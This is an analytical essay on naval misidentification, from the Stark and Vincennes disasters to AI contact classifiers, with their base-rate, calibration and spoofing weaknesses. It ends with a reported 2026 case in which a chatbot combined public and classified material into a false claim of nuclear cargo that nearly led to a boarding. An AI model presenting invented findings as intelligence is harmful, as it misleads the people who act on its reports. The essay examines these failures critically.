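Iran and Iraq were at war in 1987, and both attacked shipping in the Gulf. The United States was not a party to the war, and its frigate *Stark* was on a routine patrol in international waters. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar plane warned the ship at 20:00 that an Iraqi Mirage fighter was approaching, more than an hour before it attacked. Another American ship kept reporting that the fighter was flying the profile Iraqi pilots used when attacking ships. At 20:15 the captain told the tactical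 action officer, who ran the combat information centre in his absence, to watch the fighter closely.

The *Stark*'s own radar operators found the fighter at 21:01. Nobody told the captain, who had just gone to his cabin. At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asked permission to broadcast the standard warning, and the tactical action officer replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, but no one in the room noticed. It was then about 32 nautical miles away, within the 38-nautical-mile nominal range of its Exocet missiles.

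The pilot fired his first missile at 21:07. At about the same time, the tactical action officer saw that the aircraft had changed course, sent for the captain and ordered a warning. He also told a junior officer to take over the weapons console, but the ship's second-in-command was sitting at it and had to get up first. The sailor who operated one of the fire-control radars and the ship's close-range defensive gun had gone to the toilet. The *Stark* never fired. The first missile hit at 21:09 and the second about half a minute later, and thirty-seven sailors died.

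The rules of engagement did not cause this, since they told captains that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Staff had also warned the *Stark*'s officers that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. But the U.S. Navy inquiry found that the watch assumed the fighter would pass harmlessly and had organised itself to collect data for a routine report. Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it without its taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. He may have slightly overstated the ship's defences, because the automatic radar tracker was out of order and the defensive gun had an intermittent fault, but the crew did not try any of the ship's weapons.

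Iraq said its pilot felt sure that his target, the *Stark*, was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every vessel as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that tracking data from American ships and aircraft put the *Stark* 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone. If Iraq's account is true, the pilot made a lethal miscalculation, and the ship was undefended because its crew had misjudged him.

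### The Vincennes shoots down an airliner

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* and a frigate exchanged fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, after one group of boats shot at the cruiser's helicopter. The cruiser's crew said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places it in Iranian territorial waters. Four minutes after the cruiser opened fire, Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared.

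The *Vincennes* had Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that can track many contacts at once. Aegis taped its data on the airliner second by second, and Fogarty's team compared the tapes with what the crew had reported and remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III, 6760 (a mode that airliners use) | Mode II, 1100 (which the crew linked to Iranian F-14s) |
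| Altitude near firing | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near firing | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor | Off the usual route and moving to attack |

The false code probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. An operator had pointed his IFF equipment at the airliner as it left the airport, but the equipment did not follow moving targets automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it continued to accept replies from the area of the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator most likely matched the parked aircraft's reply to the airliner, which he then announced as an F-14.

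The crew had reasons to expect an F-14. Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airport that the contact had left, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. A sailor labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screens that the captain, Will Rogers, was watching. The petty officer who coordinated information on air contacts queried the aircraft again and got only the civil code, but he still thought it was an F-14. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

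The airliner's silence also counted against it. American ships broadcast nine warnings, five of them on a military distress channel, and some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening to the civil distress channel. Even if he was listening, he had little reason to think a warning to a fighter was meant for him.

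In the last minute, the same petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console showed it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of one account unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. The captain's chief adviser on air threats said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues, and he passed the report on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him.

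Rogers could not easily have caught the mistake. The large screens did not show altitude, and he was absorbed in the fight with the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. He made his final decision in less than a minute, and the ship's two missiles killed all 290 people aboard the aircraft. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which turned out to match the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after it was hit, as it fell.

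The senior officers who reviewed the case all defended the captain, but they disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty believed that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors made little difference. He argued that even an unidentified aircraft had to count as hostile until proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came."

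The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides good evidence against Crowe's view. In the same few minutes, members of its crew read the civil code and the rising altitude and correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. The frigate's captain also judged it no threat, though his task was easier because he was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at him.

Crowe himself had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out. The crew's mistaken beliefs had reached the country's most senior military officer.

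### How sure a crew should be before it fires

The two disasters suggest a way of working out how much certainty a crew needs. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is attacking, *F* the cost of firing on a harmless contact and *H* the cost of holding fire against a real attacker. A crew that fires is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. A crew that holds fire has an expected cost of *pH*. Firing is the better choice only when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pH*, which means

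*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If *F* and *H* are the two death tolls, 290 and 37, the threshold is 290/327, or about 0.89. The crew should then fire only if it thinks an attack is at least about eight times as likely as no attack.

This calculation depends heavily on how many sailors an attack might have killed. The *Stark* survived because its crew fought the fires for many hours. If holding fire would have sunk the *Vincennes* and killed, say, 350 sailors, the threshold would have been 0.45. The threshold is also lower for a captain who gives his own crew's lives more weight than those of strangers. The calculation also treats the decision as a single choice, but a captain can often wait another half-minute for better information, as Rogers did, or rely on shooting down the missile instead of the aircraft that launches it.

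The formula also cannot show whether *p* is right. Several people on the *Vincennes* were convinced that they faced an F-14, and a crew that puts the chance of attack at 0.95 will fire if the threshold is 0.89. On the *Stark*, the watch thought an attack so unlikely that it would have held fire under almost any threshold. On both ships, the crew's beliefs were a bigger problem than its willingness to shoot. Crowe's argument, by contrast, was about the threshold. If a contact counts as hostile until proven otherwise, a crew may fire when an attack is merely possible.

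### Open war and the gray zone

In the gray zone, a mistaken shot may also start a war. Suppose again that one mistaken killing in 20 leads to wider fighting, and that the fighting kills 10,000 people (also an invented figure). Each mistake then adds an average of 500 further deaths, which raises *F* from 290 to 790 and the threshold from 0.89 to 0.96. A real attack could start a war whether or not the crew fires first, so that risk roughly cancels out of the comparison. In open war, a mistake adds few of these further deaths because the fighting has already begun.

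The evidence is also harder to interpret. In wartime, an aircraft that flies straight at a warship and ignores its warnings is quite likely to be attacking. In the gray zone, rivals do this to pressure one another, and nearly all of them turn away. The share of contacts that really are hostile (the base rate) is much lower, so a crew should be less confident that the same behaviour signals an attack. A crew that brings the habits of its wartime training to a presence operation will be too quick to fire for both reasons.

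The *Stark* was hit during a war between other countries, and the *Vincennes* was in a local gunfight between two states that were not at war. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 was also lost in a confrontation short of war. On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian air defence crews expected the United States to strike back, but the government left the country's airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard missile unit shot down the Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

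Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar. The radar's bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the capital. The operator tried to report the target to his command, got no answer and fired without permission. A Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation, but it held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible and said their account left important questions unanswered. The operator may have read his display correctly. If so, reading it more carefully would not have helped, but checking with the airport might have.

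Two later cases happened during open hostilities. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile. The jet's two aviators ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

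The watch did not know that the cruiser's IFF equipment was faulty. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer running the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed poor joint training and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not press their captain hard enough to reconsider.

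If firing by mistake would kill two aviators and hesitating would kill 37 sailors, the formula gives a threshold of only about 5 per cent. Yet Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that investigators found the captain's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent". They judged him by all the information he could have used. A low threshold may justify firing on weak evidence when nothing better is available, but it does not excuse a crew for failing to find out that its identification equipment has broken down.

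The other case occurred during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reported that Iranian pilots claimed on state television that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles in the confusion caused by an Iranian raid. The pilots have an obvious interest in making this claim.

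### After an attack or a reprimand

The *Stark* disaster changed what American captains feared. Crowe recorded that commanders received revised rules of engagement emphasising that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The *Stark*'s captain and weapons officer were reprimanded and left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Fogarty listed "the Stark incident" among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire, fourteen months after the attack on the *Stark*.

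In the formula, a reprimand for holding fire raises *H* in the captain's mind, even though the number of lives at stake is the same. If fear of repeating the *Stark* makes that error seem three times as bad, the threshold drops from 0.89 to 0.72. A recent attack can also raise *p*, and some of that increase is justified, because the attack shows the danger is real. Fogarty's inquiry could not separate the two effects, and Rogers may not have been able to either.

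The Navy treated the opposite error more leniently. Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone involved in shooting down flight 655. Crist issued a letter of censure to the captain's air-warfare adviser, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. An officer who compared the two cases could have concluded that firing was safer for their career. That lesson may no longer hold, at least when the victims are American, because the captain of the *Gettysburg* lost his command about a month after shooting down the American jet.

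### Fatigue and long periods at high alert

People are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps, a task designed to resemble a radar watch. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Lack of sleep makes this worse. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that after 17 hours awake, people performed a coordination task about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries.

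Crist thought a combination of fatigue, stress and combat was the most reasonable explanation for the false reports aboard the *Vincennes* that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty recommended studying how stress affects crews on ships with such complex systems. Neither could say how much of the error came from fatigue, and nobody has a reliable figure for the other cases.

Long periods at high alert can push a crew towards either mistake. After a series of alarming contacts turn out to be harmless, crews learn to expect the same of the next one, as the *Stark*'s watch did. But a crew that has been told for days to expect an attack may mistake an airliner for an attacker. Crews also get used to faults in their equipment. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment and data link had been failing for weeks, yet Air Force Times reports that the watch still believed both were working on the night of the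 shootdown.

The human error rate is hard to state as a single number because it depends on the conditions. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times without shooting any down. A rested crew on a quiet day may almost never mistake an airliner for a fighter, but the same crew will be less reliable after weeks of alerts, with a gun jammed and boats closing in. A fair trial of any software meant to help the crew would have to include those harder conditions.

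## How AI identifies contacts and estimates intent

Software can help a crew track a contact, identify it and judge what it is about to do. It takes in radar, camera, sonar and identification signals, gives each contact a label and a probability, and revises both as the contact moves. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, and software might prevent that kind of error. But software also makes errors, which researchers have begun to measure.

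### From sensors to a probability

Radar gives a contact's position and movement in any weather but reveals little about what the contact is. Cameras can show nets or a gun on the deck, but only at short range and in good visibility. Underwater microphones pick up engine and propeller noise. Radar satellites cover wide areas, but *HARBOR* (2026) points out that their images show only a vessel's position and shape and give no direct information about its movement or intent.

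Most large ships identify themselves through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and course. International rules require one on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. Many small boats don't carry one, and crews that want to hide can switch theirs off. Analysts can use satellites to detect radio transmissions from such boats and try to match them with known tracks. A transmission that matches no track may come from a hidden vessel. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, tested one matching method on real AIS tracks with simulated radio detections. When the method had only one detection to work with, its score depended mostly on the AIS track itself, and when it chose the wrong ship, it tended to choose one that had a long track or was sitting still.

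Many programs use a Kalman filter to join separate detections into a track. The filter predicts the next position from the last known speed and course, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the next detection, making a smaller correction when the sensor is noisier.

A classifier then labels the contact. To classify a sound, the program turns a few seconds of recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency was at each moment. A neural network trained on many labelled spectrograms gives each type of ship a score.

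Intent is harder to estimate because no sensor measures it. Designers usually list possible intentions and train the software to recognise the movements that go with each. In *Intent Recognition for Multi-agent Systems with Incomplete Information via Spatiotemporal Feature Fusion*, Liu, Huo and colleagues used six intentions, including encirclement and interception. Intent in this sense is a pattern of manoeuvre, so software may correctly recognise an interception without showing the crew whether the people in the intercepting boat plan to ram, shoot or take photographs.

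### The Chinese coastguard simulation

In August 2026 the South China Morning Post reported on a Chinese war game in which software of this kind advised a coastguard ship. Sun Shengzhi, a professor at the China Coast Guard Academy, led the study, which the journal *Command Control & Simulation* published on 10 August. In the scenario described in Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero*, a Chinese coastguard ship protected fishing boats while four to six foreign vessels carried out surveillance and low-level harassment nearby. Vessels had to stay at least half a nautical mile apart, and rules limited the use of weapons.

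The researchers compared two ways of judging the foreign boats. Under fixed rules, as RT's *La inesperada apuesta de China por la IA* (2026) explains, any boat that crosses a set line counts as a threat. The new algorithm assigns probabilities to several possible intentions, from simple passage to ramming, and keeps updating them. In one run, it initially calculated a 72 per cent chance that a nearby boat was passing peacefully. After three boats formed a wedge and closed in from different directions, it calculated a 68 per cent chance of coordinated probing and recommended water cannon.

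Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, shows how strongly the software counted the wedge as evidence of probing. The rule multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If we assume for simplicity that passage and probing were the only possibilities, the odds of probing rose from 0.39 (28 to 72) before the wedge to 2.1 (68 to 32) after it. In effect, the software treated a wedge as about 5.5 times as likely from boats that were probing as from boats that were passing. If real fishing boats often bunch up in the same way, the correct ratio is lower.

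Over the whole test, the new system identified intentions correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for fixed rules. The ship used lethal weapons in 0.3 per cent of scenarios under the fixed rules and in none with the new system. Marine Insight reports that the rate at which vessels came too close to each other fell from 1.2 to 0.8 per cent, while RT describes the same figures as the general rate of incidents.

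These differences are small relative to the amount of testing. RT refers to dozens of simulations. If there were 60 runs, a single shooting would be a rate of 1.7 per cent, so either the 0.3 per cent counts something smaller than a run, such as a single decision, or there were many more runs. The number of runs matters because a system that shoots in 0.3 per cent of runs would complete 60 without shooting about five times in six. Ruling out that rate at the usual confidence level would take about 1,000 runs without a shooting.

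The study also comes from an interested party, since the academy trains officers for the coastguard whose restraint the simulation measured. The simulation's designers assigned each boat its intent and so determined which answers were correct. They treated water cannon as the restrained option, which it is compared with gunfire, but crews targeted with it, like the Philippine one on 5 December 2026, may not consider it restrained.

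The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with human performance. The software's 89.6 per cent is an improvement on an older program, but an experienced officer might have done better or worse than either. The researchers say that commanders would still make the decisions, and they plan to study how people and the software work together.

### Why most alarms would still be false

With 89.6 per cent accuracy, nine alarms in ten would be real only if about half of all approaches were hostile. The share of hostile approaches at sea is probably far lower, so the share of alarms that are real is probably lower too.

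Suppose that 1,000 boats approach and 10 of them are hostile. A classifier that is right 68.5 per cent of the time about both hostile and harmless boats will flag about 7 of the hostile boats and 312 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 2 per cent of its alarms will be real. One that is right 89.6 per cent of the time will flag about 9 hostile boats and 103 harmless ones. That cuts false alarms by two-thirds, but only 8 per cent of its alarms will be real.

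If *b* is the base rate and *a* is the accuracy, the share of alarms that are real is

*ba* / (*ba* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)).

The result depends more on the base rate than on the choice of system:

| Hostile approaches | Real alarms at 68.5% accuracy | Real alarms at 89.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 68.5% | 89.6% |

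The base rates in this calculation are invented. The published accuracy is an average over several intentions, but the example applies it equally to only two classes. The calculation also assumes that each boat is classified only once and that the software performs as well at sea as it did in the simulation. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the system will then miss more attackers. If 1 boat in 100 is hostile, the classifier would have to correctly classify 99.1 per cent of the harmless boats for half its alarms to be real while still catching 9 of the 10 hostile ones.

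The base rate also depends on what "hostile" means. Harassment is common near a disputed shoal, so an alarm for it may well be correct. Armed attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm for one would be false. If the system labels both as a "threat", a crew could easily mistake a harassment alarm for a warning of armed attack.

An alarm that is 8 per cent likely to be real falls far short of the 89 per cent threshold worked out earlier for shooting at a possible airliner. But it has raised the probability from 1 per cent to 8, which is a good reason to check with another sensor. If a second system with the same accuracy also flags the boat, the probability rises to 43 per cent, and a third alarm raises it to 87. These figures hold only if the systems make their mistakes independently. Two programs that read the same AIS signal will probably make the same mistake, much as several people on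 the *Vincennes* came to believe they were tracking an F-14 because of one false code.

### Contacts missing from the training data

Real attacks are rare, so there are few recordings for training software to recognise them. Research on ship sounds offers some of the best public measurements of how classifiers perform on unfamiliar data.

Researchers often cut sound recordings into short clips and divide them at random into training and test sets. Clips of the same ship then end up in both, and a network can score well by memorising individual ships. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, tested the same network in two ways, once with random clips and once with every ship confined to one set:

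| Collection of recordings | Accuracy, ships shared between sets | Accuracy, new ships only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShip (4 classes) | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| VTUAD (5 classes) | 88.8% | 41.6% |
| UniqueShip (5 classes) | 82.6% | 66.5% |

Random guessing would score 20 to 25 per cent. In all three collections the classes were ordinary vessels such as cargo ships and tugs, which are much easier to record than a rival's submarines. Doubling the number of different ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, whereas doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about 1. A navy that repeatedly records the same few foreign vessels will therefore gain less accuracy than it might expect from the number of hours recorded.

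Other studies found similar drops. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) cites published accuracies of about 95 and 98 per cent on DeepShip. Its own small network, tested only on recordings it had not trained on, scored 0.63 to 0.72 on F1, a related measure on which 1 is perfect. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) reports that the best earlier results on VTUAD fell from as much as 97 per cent in one recording scenario to about 84 per cent across three.

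A network can also mistake features of the recording site for features of the ship. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026), a program meant to recognise individual ships scored 0.857 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But 0.30 of that came from mixing recordings made at different sites, because the program was partly recognising the site. A navy that recorded friendly ships near its own bases and hostile ones near a rival's coast could train a network with the same flaw without noticing.

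A classifier would be safer if it could at least flag unfamiliar contacts. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) tested whether a network could separate ship types it had trained on from types it had not. On a scale where 50 is equivalent to guessing, the network scored 71.0 when the familiar types came from ships in the training data, but 54.3 when they came from other ships. Much of its apparent detection of unknown types was therefore detection of ships that were not in the training data.

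Software that estimates intent has gone through fewer tests outside simulations. A Chinese study of intruding boats, *Joint Intention and Trajectory Prediction for USVs in Game Environments*, reported 94.9 per cent accuracy in simulation and 88 per cent with prototype boats in a harbour basin. The error rate more than doubled, even though a harbour basin is much calmer than a disputed reef. Yin Yong, a professor of navigation in Dalian, said that no simulation can reproduce "every wave, current or unexpected situation at sea" (Luo, 2026, *China testing AI-powered patrol vessel in Shenzhen*).

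### Civilian cover, false positions and rivals who adapt

Even a correct label may mislead a crew. A classifier that labels a militia vessel a fishing boat has identified the hull correctly but cannot determine who gives the captain orders. *China's maritime hybrid warfare* (Song-Pehamberger and Klein, 2026) examines how Beijing uses civilian entities to amplify military power. As a state does this more often, a "fishing" label should reassure the crew less, and people who really are fishing face more danger.

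False position signals can do more damage, because one transmitter can affect every ship in an area. In GPS spoofing, someone broadcasts a counterfeit satellite signal that is stronger than the real one. A ship's receiver then calculates the wrong position, and its AIS transponder broadcasts that position to everyone nearby. A merchant ship could appear to enter a closed military zone without its crew knowing.

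Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched for such errors in the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They flagged positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and jumps of more than 5 km from the predicted course, then looked for places where many ships showed the same fault at once. They found 31 hotspots, and at least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025 after a spoofing incident. Another was in the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran.

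Earlier attacks in the Eastern Mediterranean made more than 100 ships appear to be at airports at the same time, according to *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026). Software can easily reject a tanker's position at an airport, but small, plausible shifts are harder to catch. To avoid false alarms, Raymaker and colleagues ignored jumps of less than 5 km and required anomalies to last for most of a 30-minute window. That is sensible for mapping spoofing around the world, but it is too slow for a crew with six minutes to decide and too coarse for a ship trying to stay half a nautical mile from its neighbour. The crew's best check is its own radar, which does not depend on the other ship's GPS.

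A ship can also falsify its own AIS signal while its navigation works normally. Looking for the same error on many ships will not catch this, because only one ship is affected. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated signs of spoofing in the Baltic, the Black Sea and around Haifa, but stresses that AIS data alone cannot establish who was responsible.

Rivals will also study the software. Sun's team ran one deception test, in which fishing boats appeared to move away while other vessels approached the coastguard ship faster from another direction. The system treated the movement as a possible trick and held its position. This is a good result, but the researchers designed the trick themselves. A real rival who learned that a wedge formation triggers water cannon could approach in a line, or form a wedge in order to be filmed being sprayed. It could also stage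 harmless approaches for months until crews stopped paying attention to the alarms. A single accuracy figure can't account for this, because accuracy will change once rivals know how the system works.

### When 68 per cent does not mean 68 per cent

A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it gives contacts a 68 per cent chance of probing, about 68 per cent of them should turn out to be probing. An accurate system can still be poorly calibrated. For example, a classifier that is right nine times in ten but always displays 99 per cent confidence is badly overconfident. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that many neural networks of the time were more confident than their accuracy justified.

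A change in the base rate can make a well-calibrated system badly overconfident. Suppose half the boats in the software's training simulation were probing, so its estimates assume that base rate. At sea, only 1 boat in 100 is probing. The software again displays 68 per cent, which means odds of 68 to 32. Correcting for the lower base rate means dividing those odds by 99, which gives a probability of about 2 per cent. The displayed figure is more than thirty times too high, even though the sensors and the classifier have worked as designed.

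Engineers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, but in the gray zone it varies by place and month. A sensible trial would record every probability the software displayed and compare it with what the contact did next. Because harmless approaches are common, a navy could learn a good deal about them from a few months of these records, but much less about real attacks.

### When better awareness calms an encounter

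The case for these systems is strongest when a crew cannot identify a contact. The Strategist's *AI is changing Indo-Pacific naval operations* (2025) argues that AI can quickly search satellite images, sonar data and AIS signals and pick out naval deployments or civilian vessels used for deception. A captain who learns early that a contact is a fishing boat has more time and less reason to be afraid. Software also does not lose concentration after half an hour at a screen. On the *Vincennes*, even a simple program that compared the spoken reports of a descent with the recorded altitude would have exposed the error.

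The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that officials could use AI before ships meet to simulate gray-zone scenarios, compare the risks of different responses and plan how to prevent misunderstandings. This seems safer than relying on an estimate during an encounter, because people have time to question the results. The results would still depend on how well the simulation represented the rival.

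But many encounters at sea do not result from ignorance. At Sabina Shoal, each crew knew which government the other served, and better identification would not have settled who had the right to be there. Better awareness can also increase the number of encounters, because a coastguard that can find every supply boat can try to block them all. The Strategist's article says AI helps China to assert its maritime claims "with greater confidence and persistence". It also warns that algorithms could misread intent because of flawed pattern recognition or biased data.

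The benefit is therefore likely to be greatest for mistakes like that of the *Vincennes*, and smaller when two coastguards recognise each other and neither will give way.

### The limits underwater

Submerged contacts are the hardest to identify. They broadcast no AIS signal, cameras have a short range in seawater, and radar hardly penetrates it. Sound travels much farther, but temperature and salinity bend its path, and the noise of waves and shipping can drown it out. Sound also carries far less data than radio, so underwater sensors and drones cannot easily share what they detect.

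Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) argues that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent". According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor, who wrote the report, think these limits sharply restrict AI "kill webs" (networks of connected sensors and weapons) and that stealth will matter more underwater than connectivity. Jones also told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a distant underwater drone.

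Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reached a similar conclusion about submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Of the technologies he examined, including quantum sensors and satellites, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, could improve detection. He called the gain evolutionary and thought a serious threat to these submarines very unlikely in the coming decades. Meanwhile, *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

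In *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen reported a much bolder forecast from a Chinese defence-industry study, that only one submarine in 20 might escape an attack. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London, doubted that this would be easy to achieve. Asia Times reports that they said it would require layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the sounds of the target vessels. The results with cargo ships and tugs suggest that the need for this data is a serious obstacle, since a classifier that has not been trained on recordings of a particular submarine may do little better than chance.

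A navy may still deploy such software before it works well. Horowitz (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China is more willing than the United States to field imperfect systems. A crew has fewer ways to check a doubtful submarine alarm than a suspicious boat, because it cannot look at the underwater contact through binoculars and may be unable to reach it by radio.

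## How errors in AI-written intelligence reach forward forces

A boarding party cannot see inside a merchant ship's containers, so it relies on intelligence reports to know what they hold. Analysts now use language models to help write these reports. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, one of them nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship of spring 2026

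CNN first reported on 18 September that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that an analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and called the operation off.

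The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, and the original intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapon parts. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

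CNN relied on anonymous sources, who did not all confirm every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage that sets out who said what:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
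| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear parts or misread something real. CNN did not say where the ship was bound either, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) pointed out. CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

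The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) reports that an official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Daily Beast that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Three senior senators then demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). A newsletter reposted by Sommer (2026) named them as the Democrats Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and said they wanted inspectors general to have "unrestricted access" to this case and any others not yet public.

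One person said the mistake "almost started a war," which may be too strong. Merchant crews seldom resist a boarding, and most boardings end without a shot. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026) describes a significant diplomatic incident as the expected result, which seems more likely than war. But if a frightened sailor or a nervous marine had started a fight, Americans would have killed Chinese civilians over a cargo that did not exist.

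### Why a chatbot names the wrong cargo

A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, choosing among continuations that its training has made likely. This process does not reliably separate facts from phrases that merely fit. The most likely continuation is usually true for well-known facts, but training data will rarely cover the cargo of one ship on one voyage. The model then depends on the documents that the user or the software supplies, and it may fill gaps with whatever usually appears in similar texts. During a war with Iran, texts about suspicious cargo in the Gulf would often have mentioned nuclear parts.

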